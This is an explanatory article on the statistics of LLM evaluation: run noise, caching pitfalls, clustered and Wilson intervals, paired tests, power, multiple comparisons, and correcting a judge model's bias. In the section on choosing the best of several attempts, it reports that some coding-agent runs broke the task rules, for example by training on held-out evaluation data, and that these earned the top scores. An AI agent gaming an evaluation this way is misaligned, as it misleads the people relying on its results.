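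In the worked example, the two versions are identical, so the item noise cancels out. With one run of each version, the scores differ by 3 points or more 58% of the time. With five runs of each, the averages differ by that much only about 15% of the time. Going from one run to five reduces the standard error of each individual score by less than a third, so a team that looked only at that number would underestimate how much repetition improved its comparison.

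Wang compared run noise with item noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise was usually larger. HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, is typical. With one run of each model, two models' scores have to differ by about 8 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Averaging over enough runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

This is consistent with the small gains Zhou and colleagues found, because their percentages are about the interval around one model's score. Their comparisons were also harder than a product team's usually are. The 16 models came from five providers, and different models tend to fail on different problems, so less of the item noise cancels out. Even after five runs, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking were too close to separate.

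Detecting a small difference between agents takes many runs. For a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points at the 5% significance level takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a gain of 1 point takes 36. Thirty-six runs of 500 tasks is 18,000 attempts per agent, and even then, the result only shows which agent is better on those 500 tasks. A gain of 10 points can show up in a single run, so one run is often enough to choose between a good agent and a bad one.

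Run-to-run variation is a bigger problem for teams that test on a single task of their own, because they have no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that was on time. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The six averages differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination, 0.0107.

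When two agents using the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. Telling apart the agents that differed most on a given model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Switching to a larger model brought a clear average gain of 0.0091, but the smaller model still came out ahead 28% of the time when each was run once. These results come from one task with an unusual scoring scale, so the percentages won't transfer directly, but many teams choose a coding agent after trying each candidate once or twice.

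### More questions or more runs?

Running 200 questions once each gives the shop a standard error of 2.8 points, the same as running 100 questions five times each, but takes 200 replies instead of 500. If new questions are free, running as many as possible once each therefore gives the most precise estimate of a single score, and the usual default of one run per question is a good choice.

Questions are rarely free, though, because someone has to write them and check the reference answers. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per question that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget:

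K* = √( ( E[ p_i(1 − p_i) ] / Var(p_i) ) × ( cost of a question / cost of a run ) )

Suppose the shop has $500, a new question costs $2 to write and check, and each reply costs 2 cents to generate and grade. The formula gives about 13 runs per question.

| Runs per question | Questions the shop can afford | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 247 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 238 | 1.8 points |
| 13 | 221 | 1.7 points |

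By going from one run to five, the shop gives up only nine questions and cuts the error by more than a quarter. Going from five runs to 13 gains almost nothing. For an agent that costs several dollars per attempt, the same formula would favor running more tasks once each.

In July 2026, the job site Indeed similarly advised developers to start with three or five runs per item if the budget allows, then use the results to decide whether more would help. Unlike adding items, adding runs can narrow the interval only up to a point, but Indeed points out that extra runs are often cheaper.

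*Indeed* also tested how much the benefit of repeated runs depends on the model. It measured how much step-by-step reasoning improved five small models' performance on the mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each model answered each question five times with this reasoning and five times without it, at temperature zero. On mathematics, using five runs instead of one narrowed the interval around the gain by 3% for Gemma 3 12B and by 54% for Qwen 3 8B. Gemma's gain was large and much the same in every run. For Qwen, the difference was about one point, and most of its variation was run noise. A team can't tell in advance how much repetition will help, so a small pilot with repeated runs makes sense before a large evaluation. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs for such a pilot.

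Some evaluators already run small benchmarks more times than large ones. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), in fall 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran AIME25, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, ten times, and MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, once. This is sensible for ranking models on those particular problems. But the ten runs all use the same 30 problems, so a model's average could still be several points away from what it would get on another year's competition.

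### When a repeat is only a copy

Many tools can cache a model's replies, meaning they store and reuse them. This saves time and money, and it is the right choice when a team is changing only its grading rule and wants to grade the same replies again. But reusing a stored reply adds no information about how much the model's replies vary.

Promptfoo caches replies by default and keeps them for 14 days, according to promptfoo's *Caching*. If the shop tests its chatbot on Monday and repeats the test on Tuesday, promptfoo can replay Monday's replies. The score will then be exactly 80% again, and the team may conclude that its chatbot is perfectly consistent. The user has to add the `--no-cache` option to get fresh replies.

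Until April 2026, promptfoo switched the cache off whenever a user asked for several repetitions, which was expensive but gave fresh replies every time. A code change by mldangelo-oai (2026), *fix(cache): cache repeated evals by repeat index*, replaced that rule with a separate cache for each repetition. The first time a team asks for five repetitions, it still gets five separate replies to each question. If it runs the same test again within 14 days, it gets the same five replies. In the developer's trial with two repetitions, the second test replayed the rows of the first and marked them as cached, so a user can see the reuse in the individual rows but not in the score.

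In Inspect, caching is off by default, and once a user turns it on, stored replies last a week unless the user changes that. UK AISI's *Caching* explains that the tool looks up a stored reply by the model, the conversation, the settings and the repetition number, so repetitions get separate replies here too. Setting `per_epoch=False` removes this separation, so all five repetitions of a question can receive the same stored reply. The results would look like five runs in perfect agreement but would be only as precise as one run.

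Caching can also hide changes to the model. Many model names are aliases for whichever version the provider currently offers. When the provider updates the model, Inspect's cache keeps returning the old version's replies until they expire, so UK AISI advises naming the exact version. A nightly test meant to catch such updates could miss one for a week with Inspect's cache on, or for two weeks with promptfoo's.

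Prompt caching, a separate feature that model providers offer, doesn't cause this problem. It saves the work of processing the same input again, but the model still writes a new reply.

### Average, best of several, or every time

Once a team has several results per question, it has to combine them, and each way of combining them answers a different question. The average of the runs estimates the share of single replies that are correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Pass^k, or pass-all-k, is the chance that all k of them pass. In terms of the p_i used above:

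average = E[ p_i ]

pass@k = E[ 1 − (1 − p_i)^k ]

pass^k = E[ p_i^k ]

For k = 1 all three are the same. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the system is completely consistent. A team can also take a majority vote. Here are the results for five runs of the same three chatbots as before, all with an average of 80%:

| Chatbot | At least one of five passes | Most of the five pass | All five pass |
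| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always passes 80, always fails 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always passes 60, passes 40 half the time | 99% | 80% | 61% |
| Has an 80% chance on every question | nearly 100% | 94% | 33% |

If the shop wants to know how many customers get a correct answer, it should use the average, because each customer sees one reply. If it needs customers who ask the same thing to get the same correct answer, for example about legal rights to a refund, it should use pass-all-k. Pass@k suits products that can try several times and recognize a good result, such as a coding agent whose work has to pass a set of tests. It is of little use for a support chatbot, because the chatbot has no reference answer to check its replies against when a real customer writes in.

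The gaps can be just as wide for real systems. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding agent DeepSWE-preview, run in one scaffold, solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. They estimated these figures from ten runs by averaging over every possible set of five, which is more precise than running the agent five times.

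A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the team says how it combined the runs. If the shop replaced Inspect's default average with `max`, which keeps the highest score for each question, the score of the middle chatbot in the table would rise from 80% to 99% with five repetitions, even though the chatbot had not improved. According to LangChain, LangSmith also shows the average, and users can click a score to see the individual runs or their standard deviation.

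Majority votes can mislead in the same way. In a simulation by Indeed, a model was right 70% of the time, but a majority vote over three runs was right about 78% of the time because a single wrong answer was usually outvoted. The higher score is appropriate if the product also takes a vote before it answers, but it overstates the accuracy customers will get if the product answers only once. When Indeed simulated five runs, the 95% confidence intervals around the majority-vote score almost never contained the true accuracy of a single reply.

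Taking the best of several attempts can also mean choosing one that cheated. In the flight-delay study, keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the typical result by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model. But 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data that the task reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A team that kept the top score without checking would have been most likely to pick one of them, so it needs to check each attempt against the rules before choosing the best.

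## What do printed error bars cover, and when can they settle a comparison?

When an evaluation tool prints a score of 80% with a standard error of 4 points, it has normally computed that error from the individual grades alone. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that there are enough of them for the formula to work. Product teams often break both assumptions by writing questions in batches and keeping test sets small. Even a correct standard error describes only one system's score, not the difference between two systems' scores.

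### When questions resemble one another

DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so the questions aren't independent. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP and two other benchmarks, first treating every question as independent and then accounting for groups of related questions.

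| Benchmark | How the questions are grouped | Standard error, ignoring groups | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 questions on 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 250 math problems in 10 languages each | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

On DROP, the standard error calculated without accounting for groups of related questions is less than a third of the correct one, so the 9,622 questions measured the score about as precisely as 1,000 unrelated questions would have.

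The clustered formula adds a term to the ordinary one:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If the model tends to score above average on both questions in a pair or below average on both, most of the products are positive and the error grows. If the questions in a group have nothing in common, the products roughly cancel.

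A simpler version helps with planning. If each group has m questions, and scores on any two questions in a group have a correlation of ρ, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the shop writes five questions for each page of its help center, 200 in all, and the correlation within each page's group is 0.5. The factor is √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.73. For a score of 80%, the tool would print a standard error of 2.8 points when the right figure is 4.9, and the 200 questions would give only as much precision as about 67 independent ones.

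Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how badly this can mislead. Qiu had a small open-weight model answer problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers, then repeatedly drew samples of 100 problems. The sample scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but it contained the model's score on the whole pool of problems 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

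Some groupings matter less. In the same study's analysis of public results on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, two tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

Clustered errors need many groups to be reliable. Qiu tried a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole groups instead of single questions. Its 95% intervals contained the right score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project, because one group gives no information about how groups differ. Inspect's clustered interval partly compensates for having few groups by using a larger multiplier (2.26 instead of 1.96 for ten groups). A better remedy is to estimate the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark and widen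 the ordinary interval by the factor above. In Qiu's tests on concentrated samples, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. A team that has already run its test set many times can make this estimate with almost no extra work.

Repeated grades for the same question also form a group. If the shop runs 100 questions five times and treats the 500 grades as independent, it will get a standard error of 1.8 points for a score of 80%. If the chatbot gets the same 80 questions right every time, the correct standard error is still 4.0 points. Inspect avoids this mistake by default because it averages the grades for each question, but if users switch averaging off, the standard metrics treat every run as a separate score.

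### Small tests and perfect scores

The ordinary interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how well this works for small tests. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests of each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. They did worse with fewer questions, as did bootstrap intervals.

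The 92.5% is an average over all pass rates, and the formula is less reliable for very good or very bad systems. If the shop's chatbot had a true pass rate of 95% and the shop tested it on 100 questions, the interval would contain that rate only about 88% of the time.

For a perfect score of 50 out of 50, the plain standard error is zero, and so is the bootstrap's, since resampling 50 passes can only produce 50 passes. The Wilson interval instead runs from about 93% to 100%. It consists of every true pass rate θ that satisfies

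|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √( θ(1 − θ) / n )

where p is the observed score. The plain interval has p under the square root where this one has θ. A chatbot with a true pass rate of 93% would still pass 50 questions in a row about 3% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues show the same failures in real data. On a 20-question LangChain test of tool use and a 15-question math competition, some of the plain intervals extended past 100% and others had no width. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, which puts many product teams in this range.

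Bowyer and colleagues agree that the plain formula is good enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that no fixed number of questions makes it safe, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. This is convincing for the Wilson interval, because switching to it in Inspect only means naming a different metric. But for a typical product test with 100 or more questions, small sample size is a lesser problem than shared templates. Small samples reduced the coverage of a 95% interval to 92.5% in these simulations, while shared templates reduced it to 51% in Qiu's.

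A small test with grouped questions has both problems at once. In the simulations, neither the plain nor the clustered formula gave reliable intervals for such tests, but a Bayesian model that explicitly included the groups did. The model starts with a wide range of possible pass rates and updates it with the results.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Suppose the shop tests two versions of its chatbot on the same 200 questions. Version A passes 160 (80%) and version B passes 168 (84%). The plain 95% intervals are 74.5% to 85.5% for A and 78.9% to 89.1% for B. Because these overlap, many people would conclude that the difference is noise. The UK AI Security Institute mentions checking whether two models' intervals overlap as a use for Inspect's confidence interval.

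Requiring that two 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether two scores differ. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. But the errors of two independent scores partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of one score. A gap of 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.77 standard errors is therefore enough for significance at the 5% level.

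*Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, confirmed this by simulation. In a typical set of 10,000 simulations with no real difference, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, whereas a 5% test should find no difference 95% of the time. Checking for overlap between 84% intervals came closest to matching the 5% test. The misreading is common enough that *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists it among false interpretations.

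*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, points out that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Printed error bars can therefore settle a comparison when the gap is large, provided they account for any groups, but they can't show that a smaller gap is noise.

### Comparing the same questions one by one

The shop knows how each version did on each question, which is more informative than two averages. Say B passes 14 questions that A fails, and A passes 6 that B fails. On the other 180 questions, the two versions get the same grade.

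The paired method subtracts A's score from B's on every question and treats the 200 differences as the data. Fourteen of them are +1, six are −1 and the rest are 0, so the average gain is 8/200, or 4 points. The standard error of the gain is

SE(gain) = √( (d − δ²) / n )

where d is the share of questions on which the versions differ (0.10) and δ is the gain (0.04). This gives 2.2 points, so the 95% interval is 4 ± 4.3 points. If the shop ignored the pairing and combined the two printed standard errors, it would get 4 ± 7.5. Neither interval excludes zero, so neither settles the question. To pass the overlap test, B would have needed a gain of more than 10 points.

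The 180 questions with equal grades don't show which version is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. McNemar's test therefore uses only the questions on which the systems differ and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as theirs would be if each question were a coin flip. Twenty flips give a split of 14 to 6 or more uneven about 12% of the time. If just one of the six had gone to B instead, the split would have been 15 to 5. A split at least that uneven happens about 4% of the time, so the shop would have had a "significant" gain of 5 points.

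One version may still be better when the difference isn't significant, and the shop has to choose one. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can directly estimate the probability that one system is better. A simple Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every possible split of the 20 questions as equally likely gives a 96% chance that B is better on questions like these. That is probably too high if most of the shop's edits make little difference. Even so, choosing B is reasonable if it costs no more to run and has no obvious new faults, though advertising a 4-point improvement would not be.

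A paired analysis needs fewer questions than an unpaired one to detect the same gap between two models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, analyzed 40 comparisons between five open-weight models, using per-question results from LM Evaluation Harness. In the median comparison, an unpaired analysis would have needed 2.15 times as many questions. The factor ranged from 1.3 to 5.4 because the questions that two models get wrong overlap much more in some pairs than in others.

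Wang found that, with one run of each model, a gap of about 8 points on HumanEval is needed for significance. That figure is for a paired comparison, and an unpaired one would need about 11 points.

Readers of a published table usually don't have the per-question results. Wang offers them a rule of thumb based on many pairs of models. With one run per question, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of a single model's score, so a gap of less than twice the printed standard error is weak evidence that the models differ. For the shop, this rule would require a gain of about 5.5 points, compared with 4.3 from the full calculation. The rule doesn't account for groups of questions, and it can't be exact for every pair. Two versions of one model may give nearly identical answers while both differ greatly from a third, so one error bar per model can't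 suit every comparison in a table.

Some error bars cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. Wang criticizes the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench for reporting such intervals. The benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks, so the choice of tasks is likely to affect the scores.

### How many questions does a comparison need?

The shop's comparison was unlikely from the start to settle which version was better. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. If B is truly 4 points better and the versions differ on 10% of questions, a paired comparison on 200 questions has a power of only about 44%.

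Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of questions this requires at the 5% significance level is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To detect a gain of 4 points, the shop needs about 490 questions. Because δ is squared, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many questions.

| True gain | Versions differ on 10% of questions | 20% | 30% |
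| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,620 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,890 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 | 23,500 |

Part of the disagreement between two versions is random, and repeated runs can average it out. The chatbot from the earlier example, which always passes 60 of 100 questions and passes the other 40 half the time, gets different grades on about 20% of questions when the shop runs it twice. To detect a 3-point improvement to that chatbot, the shop would need about 1,740 questions with one run of each version. With five runs of each, it would need about 350, if the improvement is spread evenly over the 40% of questions the chatbot sometimes fails. The number of replies would stay about the same, but the shop would have far fewer questions to write.

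Miller's version of the formula includes this effect. In one of his examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. In another, with no run noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, so he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That is sensible for benchmarks that have to separate similar models, but few product teams could write that many questions, and a team looking for a 10-point improvement doesn't need that many.

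Specialized benchmarks are often far smaller. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents act only within their authorization, has 45 paired scenarios for each comparison. The smallest effect it can reliably detect ranges from 18.5 points, if the results differ on ten scenarios, to 42.4 points, if they differ on all 45. *PolyRoute* (2026), a routing benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items. Its top five fine-tuned systems differ on an average of 3.6% of items, so at a stricter 1% significance level the smallest gap it can detect is about 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap among the five (2.8 points). *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems within each language because it has only about 26 items per language, but most leaderboards publish rankings even when their samples are too small to support them.

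Low power also inflates the differences that do reach significance. Suppose B is truly 2 points better, and the shop again has 200 questions with 10% disagreement. The result will be significant about one time in seven. When it is, the measured gain will be more than 4 points, over twice the true gain, because a smaller one would not be significant. A team that keeps only its significant improvements will therefore overestimate how much it has improved.

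A team that doesn't check what a standard power calculator's answer means can easily plan a test half as large as it should be. Kotawala tried five formulas and programs on two models with true scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results. The right number of questions was 1,028, but three of the five gave 515 after a common adjustment for pairing. The calculators aren't wrong, but the output of those three counts the noise in only one of the two models.

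### Pass thresholds and false alarms

Many teams never run a significance test and instead set a rule, such as blocking a release if the score drops by 3 points or more. For the chatbot with 40 uncertain questions out of 100, this rule would block about 29% of versions that are exactly as good as the baseline if the shop runs each version once.

With a threshold of 8 points, fewer than 5% of unchanged versions would fail, but a version that was truly 8 points worse would pass almost half the time. Running both versions five times is better, because the 3-point rule would then block about 7% of unchanged versions and still catch most drops of 5 points or more.

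*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) shows what a release check can and can't establish with few items. Its developers deliberately damaged an AI system for handling support tickets and compared it with the latest baseline on 60 samples per dataset. When they removed key safety rules, the share of replies that followed policy fell by 93 to 97 points, a drop too large to need a statistical test. When they biased how the system routed tickets, one of the two datasets showed drops of only 1 point in routing and 2 in policy. One sample out of 60 is 1.7 points, so the check failed this version over about one sample. The developers had introduced a real fault, so the alarm was correct, but a check this sensitive could easily block an unchanged version.

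A team can measure its false alarm rate by comparing a system with itself, which is called an A/A test. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, did this for a business-analysis agent with 1,136 real users and 8,537 conversation turns. They split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven metrics. The halves did not really differ, but a test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits.

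If the seven metrics and the turns had all been independent, only about 28% of splits would have produced a false alarm. Much of the excess over that rate probably came from clustering, since each user contributes many similar turns and a few heavy users can move an average. Ren and Ahn then grouped the turns by user and used half of the splits to choose a threshold for each metric. On the other half, the false alarm rate fell to 4.5%.

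The new check was less sensitive. The agent normally failed on 3.6% of turns, and the check could reliably catch only a rise of 3.2 points or more, which nearly doubles the failure rate. The share of users' requests that they had to repeat, one measure of frustration, had to rise by 18 points before the check could reliably catch it. The data limit what the check can detect, so a team that sets a tighter threshold will mostly catch noise. A small team may be better off reading the failed conversations than watching for a change of 1 or 2 points in the average.

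### Choosing the best of many

The best score from several runs tends to be a lucky one, as with Braintrust's highlighted results, and the same is true of the best score from several prompts. If the shop runs ten equally good versions of its instructions once each on the same 100 questions, and all behave like the chatbot above, the best score will average about 85%, which is 5 points too high. Running the winning version again would remove most of this error. If the versions do differ, the winner may also suit these questions unusually well, so a new set of questions is a better check.

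Significance tests have the same problem. When nothing differs, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive in one of 20 comparisons on average, so the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent comparisons is 64%. Comparing every pair among ten sets of instructions takes 45 tests.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values (the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. With 45 comparisons, it tests the smallest against 5%/45, the next against 5%/44, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This protection requires more data. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of questions needed for each comparison.

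Checking the results repeatedly has a similar effect. If a team keeps adding questions and stops as soon as the gain is significant, each check is another opportunity for a false positive. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a test that stays valid however often the team checks also needed about twice as many questions. Teams can avoid needing these extra questions by deciding in advance how many to run.

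Published rankings rarely come with any of these corrections. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, introduces a free Python library that reads per-question results from LM Evaluation Harness and HELM and runs paired tests, clustered intervals and corrections for multiple comparisons. As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalyzed a table from Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which gives the scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. The nine models make 36 pairs. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant:

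| Neighbors in the ranking | Gap | Corrected p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 0.065 |

These models are old, but gaps of this size are typical of leaderboards. The table gives only each model's average, so Chandrahas had to reconstruct lists of right and wrong answers that matched the averages and compare them with an unpaired test. A paired test on the real answers would be more powerful, so, as Chandrahas says, three is an upper bound on the number of gaps that 14,042 questions can't resolve. Without the correction, all three gaps would have passed an ordinary 5% test. If pairing helped as much as it did in Kotawala's median comparison, all three would probably pass even with the correction.

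The bound also assumes that the questions are independent, but MMLU groups its questions by subject. Kotawala used per-question results for the top ten models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard to calculate which of the nine gaps between adjacent models the benchmark's 12,032 questions could detect with 80% power. Four gaps were too small to detect when the questions were treated as independent, and six were too small when they were clustered by the benchmark's 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models, for example, were 6.6 points apart. Detecting that gap would take 432 independent questions, but the clustered calculation required 13,621 because the gap came mainly from a few subjects.

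The right count depends on the claim. The lower count is suitable for comparing the models on these 14 subjects. A claim about subjects in general should group by subject, because a different choice of subjects might have reversed the models' order.

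## What uncertainty does a judge model add to a score?

The error bars so far assume that every grade is right, but a judge model gets some grades wrong. The usual standard error accounts for mistakes that vary from one call to the next, because they increase the spread of the grades, but not for a judge being too strict or too lenient overall.

### The judge a team gets by default

Inspect's built-in judge uses the model the user names as grader. If the user names none, the model being tested grades its own answers, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*. The default model for promptfoo's general-purpose judge depends on which company's API key the user has. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* lists GPT-5 for an OpenAI key and Claude Sonnet 5 for an Anthropic key, so two colleagues with different keys can get different scores for the same replies.

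Several tools also offer G-Eval, a method in which the judge turns a short criterion into grading steps and then applies them. DeepEval's *G-Eval*, promptfoo's *G-Eval* and the documentation of Comet's tool Opik show that the settings differ between tools. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

| Built-in judge | Default model | Temperature | Calls per output | What counts as a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
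| Inspect, `model_graded_qa` | The model being tested | The provider's default, often above 0 | 1 | A verdict of "correct" |
| Promptfoo, `llm-rubric` | Depends on the API key | 0 for OpenAI models, but GPT-5 ignores it | 1 | The judge's own pass or fail |
| Promptfoo, G-Eval | GPT-4.1 | — | 2 | A score of at least 0.7 |
| DeepEval, G-Eval | GPT-5.4 | — | 1, plus one to write the steps | A score of at least 0.5 |
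| Opik, G-Eval | GPT-5 nano | — | — | — |

A reply that scores 0.6 can pass in DeepEval and fail in promptfoo. Promptfoo's `llm-rubric` has no pass mark unless the user sets one, so a reply passes if the judge returns "pass", even with a score of 0. If the judge returns only a score, any score above zero passes, so a rubric that gives partial credit will pass partly correct answers.

Default judges also change over time. Older DeepEval documentation from Confident AI lists GPT-4o as the default judge, so a team that updates the software can see its score change even though its product is the same. Databricks avoids this in its version of DeepEval's model-based scorers by requiring users to name the judge.

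Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always work either. Letta's *Rubric Graders* describes a tool that uses zero by default but switches to 1 for reasoning models, even if the user asks for zero.

Sometimes the judge fails to return a usable grade. Inspect leaves such an item unscored and excludes it from the average. The tool described in Microsoft's *Grader* counts a judge call that still fails after two retries as a score of 0. If 5% of judge calls failed at random on a chatbot with an 80% pass rate, the reported rate would still be 80% under Inspect's rule but 76% under the other.

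None of the judges in the table needs human labels to run. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* recommends the extra step of labeling 30 to 50 examples by hand, improving the rubric until the judge agrees with more than 90% of the labels, and then checking the judge on held-out examples. This is good advice, but a judge can meet the target and still be unreliable. Agreement on 45 of 50 examples is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 79% to 96%. And if 45 of the 50 examples are good answers, a judge that accepts everything will reach 90% agreement without catching a bad one.

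### Inconsistent judges and biased judges

A judge model can be inconsistent, grading the same reply differently on different calls, or biased, making the same kind of mistake every time.

A team can easily measure a judge's inconsistency by having it grade the same stored replies twice. Repeating the whole evaluation doesn't isolate that inconsistency. As Braintrust's *How to deal with nondeterminism* explains, each Braintrust trial reruns both the product and the judge, so the scores mix variation from both.

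Teams can do a lot to reduce a judge model's inconsistency. According to DeepEval, most of it arises when users supply only a criterion, because the judge then writes new grading steps for every run. Its advice is that users write the steps themselves. Vague rubrics are the main cause according to Promptfoo, which suggests pass/fail or three-point scales instead of scores from 1 to 10. In Inspect, users can set the judge's temperature to zero where the model allows it, although UK AISI warns that some disagreement can remain.

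Repeated grading doesn't remove a judge's bias. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives good answers to 80% of questions, and its judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. The judge will pass 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of replies correctly and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% wrongly, for a score of 76%. If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, five rounds of grading will all give 76%, which is 4 points too low.

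If the mistakes were instead independent from call to call, the average over five rounds would still be about 76%, but a majority vote over five calls would outvote most single mistakes and bring the score to about 80%. Real judges probably make some errors that a vote can fix and others that come from misreading the rubric the same way each time.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the judge's consistency first, then its match with human ratings. More detailed rubrics and a different rating scale can improve consistency. A poor match is harder to fix. Rescaling the judge's scores can help on language tasks, but on vision tasks the judges seemed to measure something different than the humans did, which rescaling can't correct.

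### Correcting the score

If the team knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the judge's pass rate to the true one. The formula comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses two properties of the judge:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of good answers that the judge accepts.
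- **Specificity** is the share of bad answers that the judge rejects.

The judge's pass rate consists of the good answers it accepts and the bad answers it fails to reject:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.7, or 80%.

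This judge would give a perfect chatbot 90% and a useless one 20%. Its score is correct only when the true rate is 67%, where the two kinds of mistake cancel. It overstates quality below that rate and understates it above. It also shrinks differences, so a true gain of 10 points shows up as 7.

The correction divides by Youden's J, which measures how informative the judge's verdicts are. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. As J approaches 0, the correction becomes useless because it divides by a tiny number.

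### The uncertainty that the correction reveals

With 200 verdicts and a pass rate of 76%, the ordinary 95% interval is about ±6 points, or 70% to 82%, which happens to include the true pass rate of 80%. With 2,000 verdicts, the interval would be about 74% to 78% and would exclude it. If the judge's errors aren't corrected, more data makes the interval more misleading because it narrows around the wrong value.

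In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with 1,000 verdicts from a judge that accepted 90% of good answers and rejected 70% of bad ones. The ordinary 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the judge's errors roughly cancelled out.

Their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, but such intervals are wider. In practice the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that humans have labeled, and those estimates are uncertain too. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

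[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate from n verdicts, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ good answers, and q₀ is the specificity estimated from m₀ bad ones.

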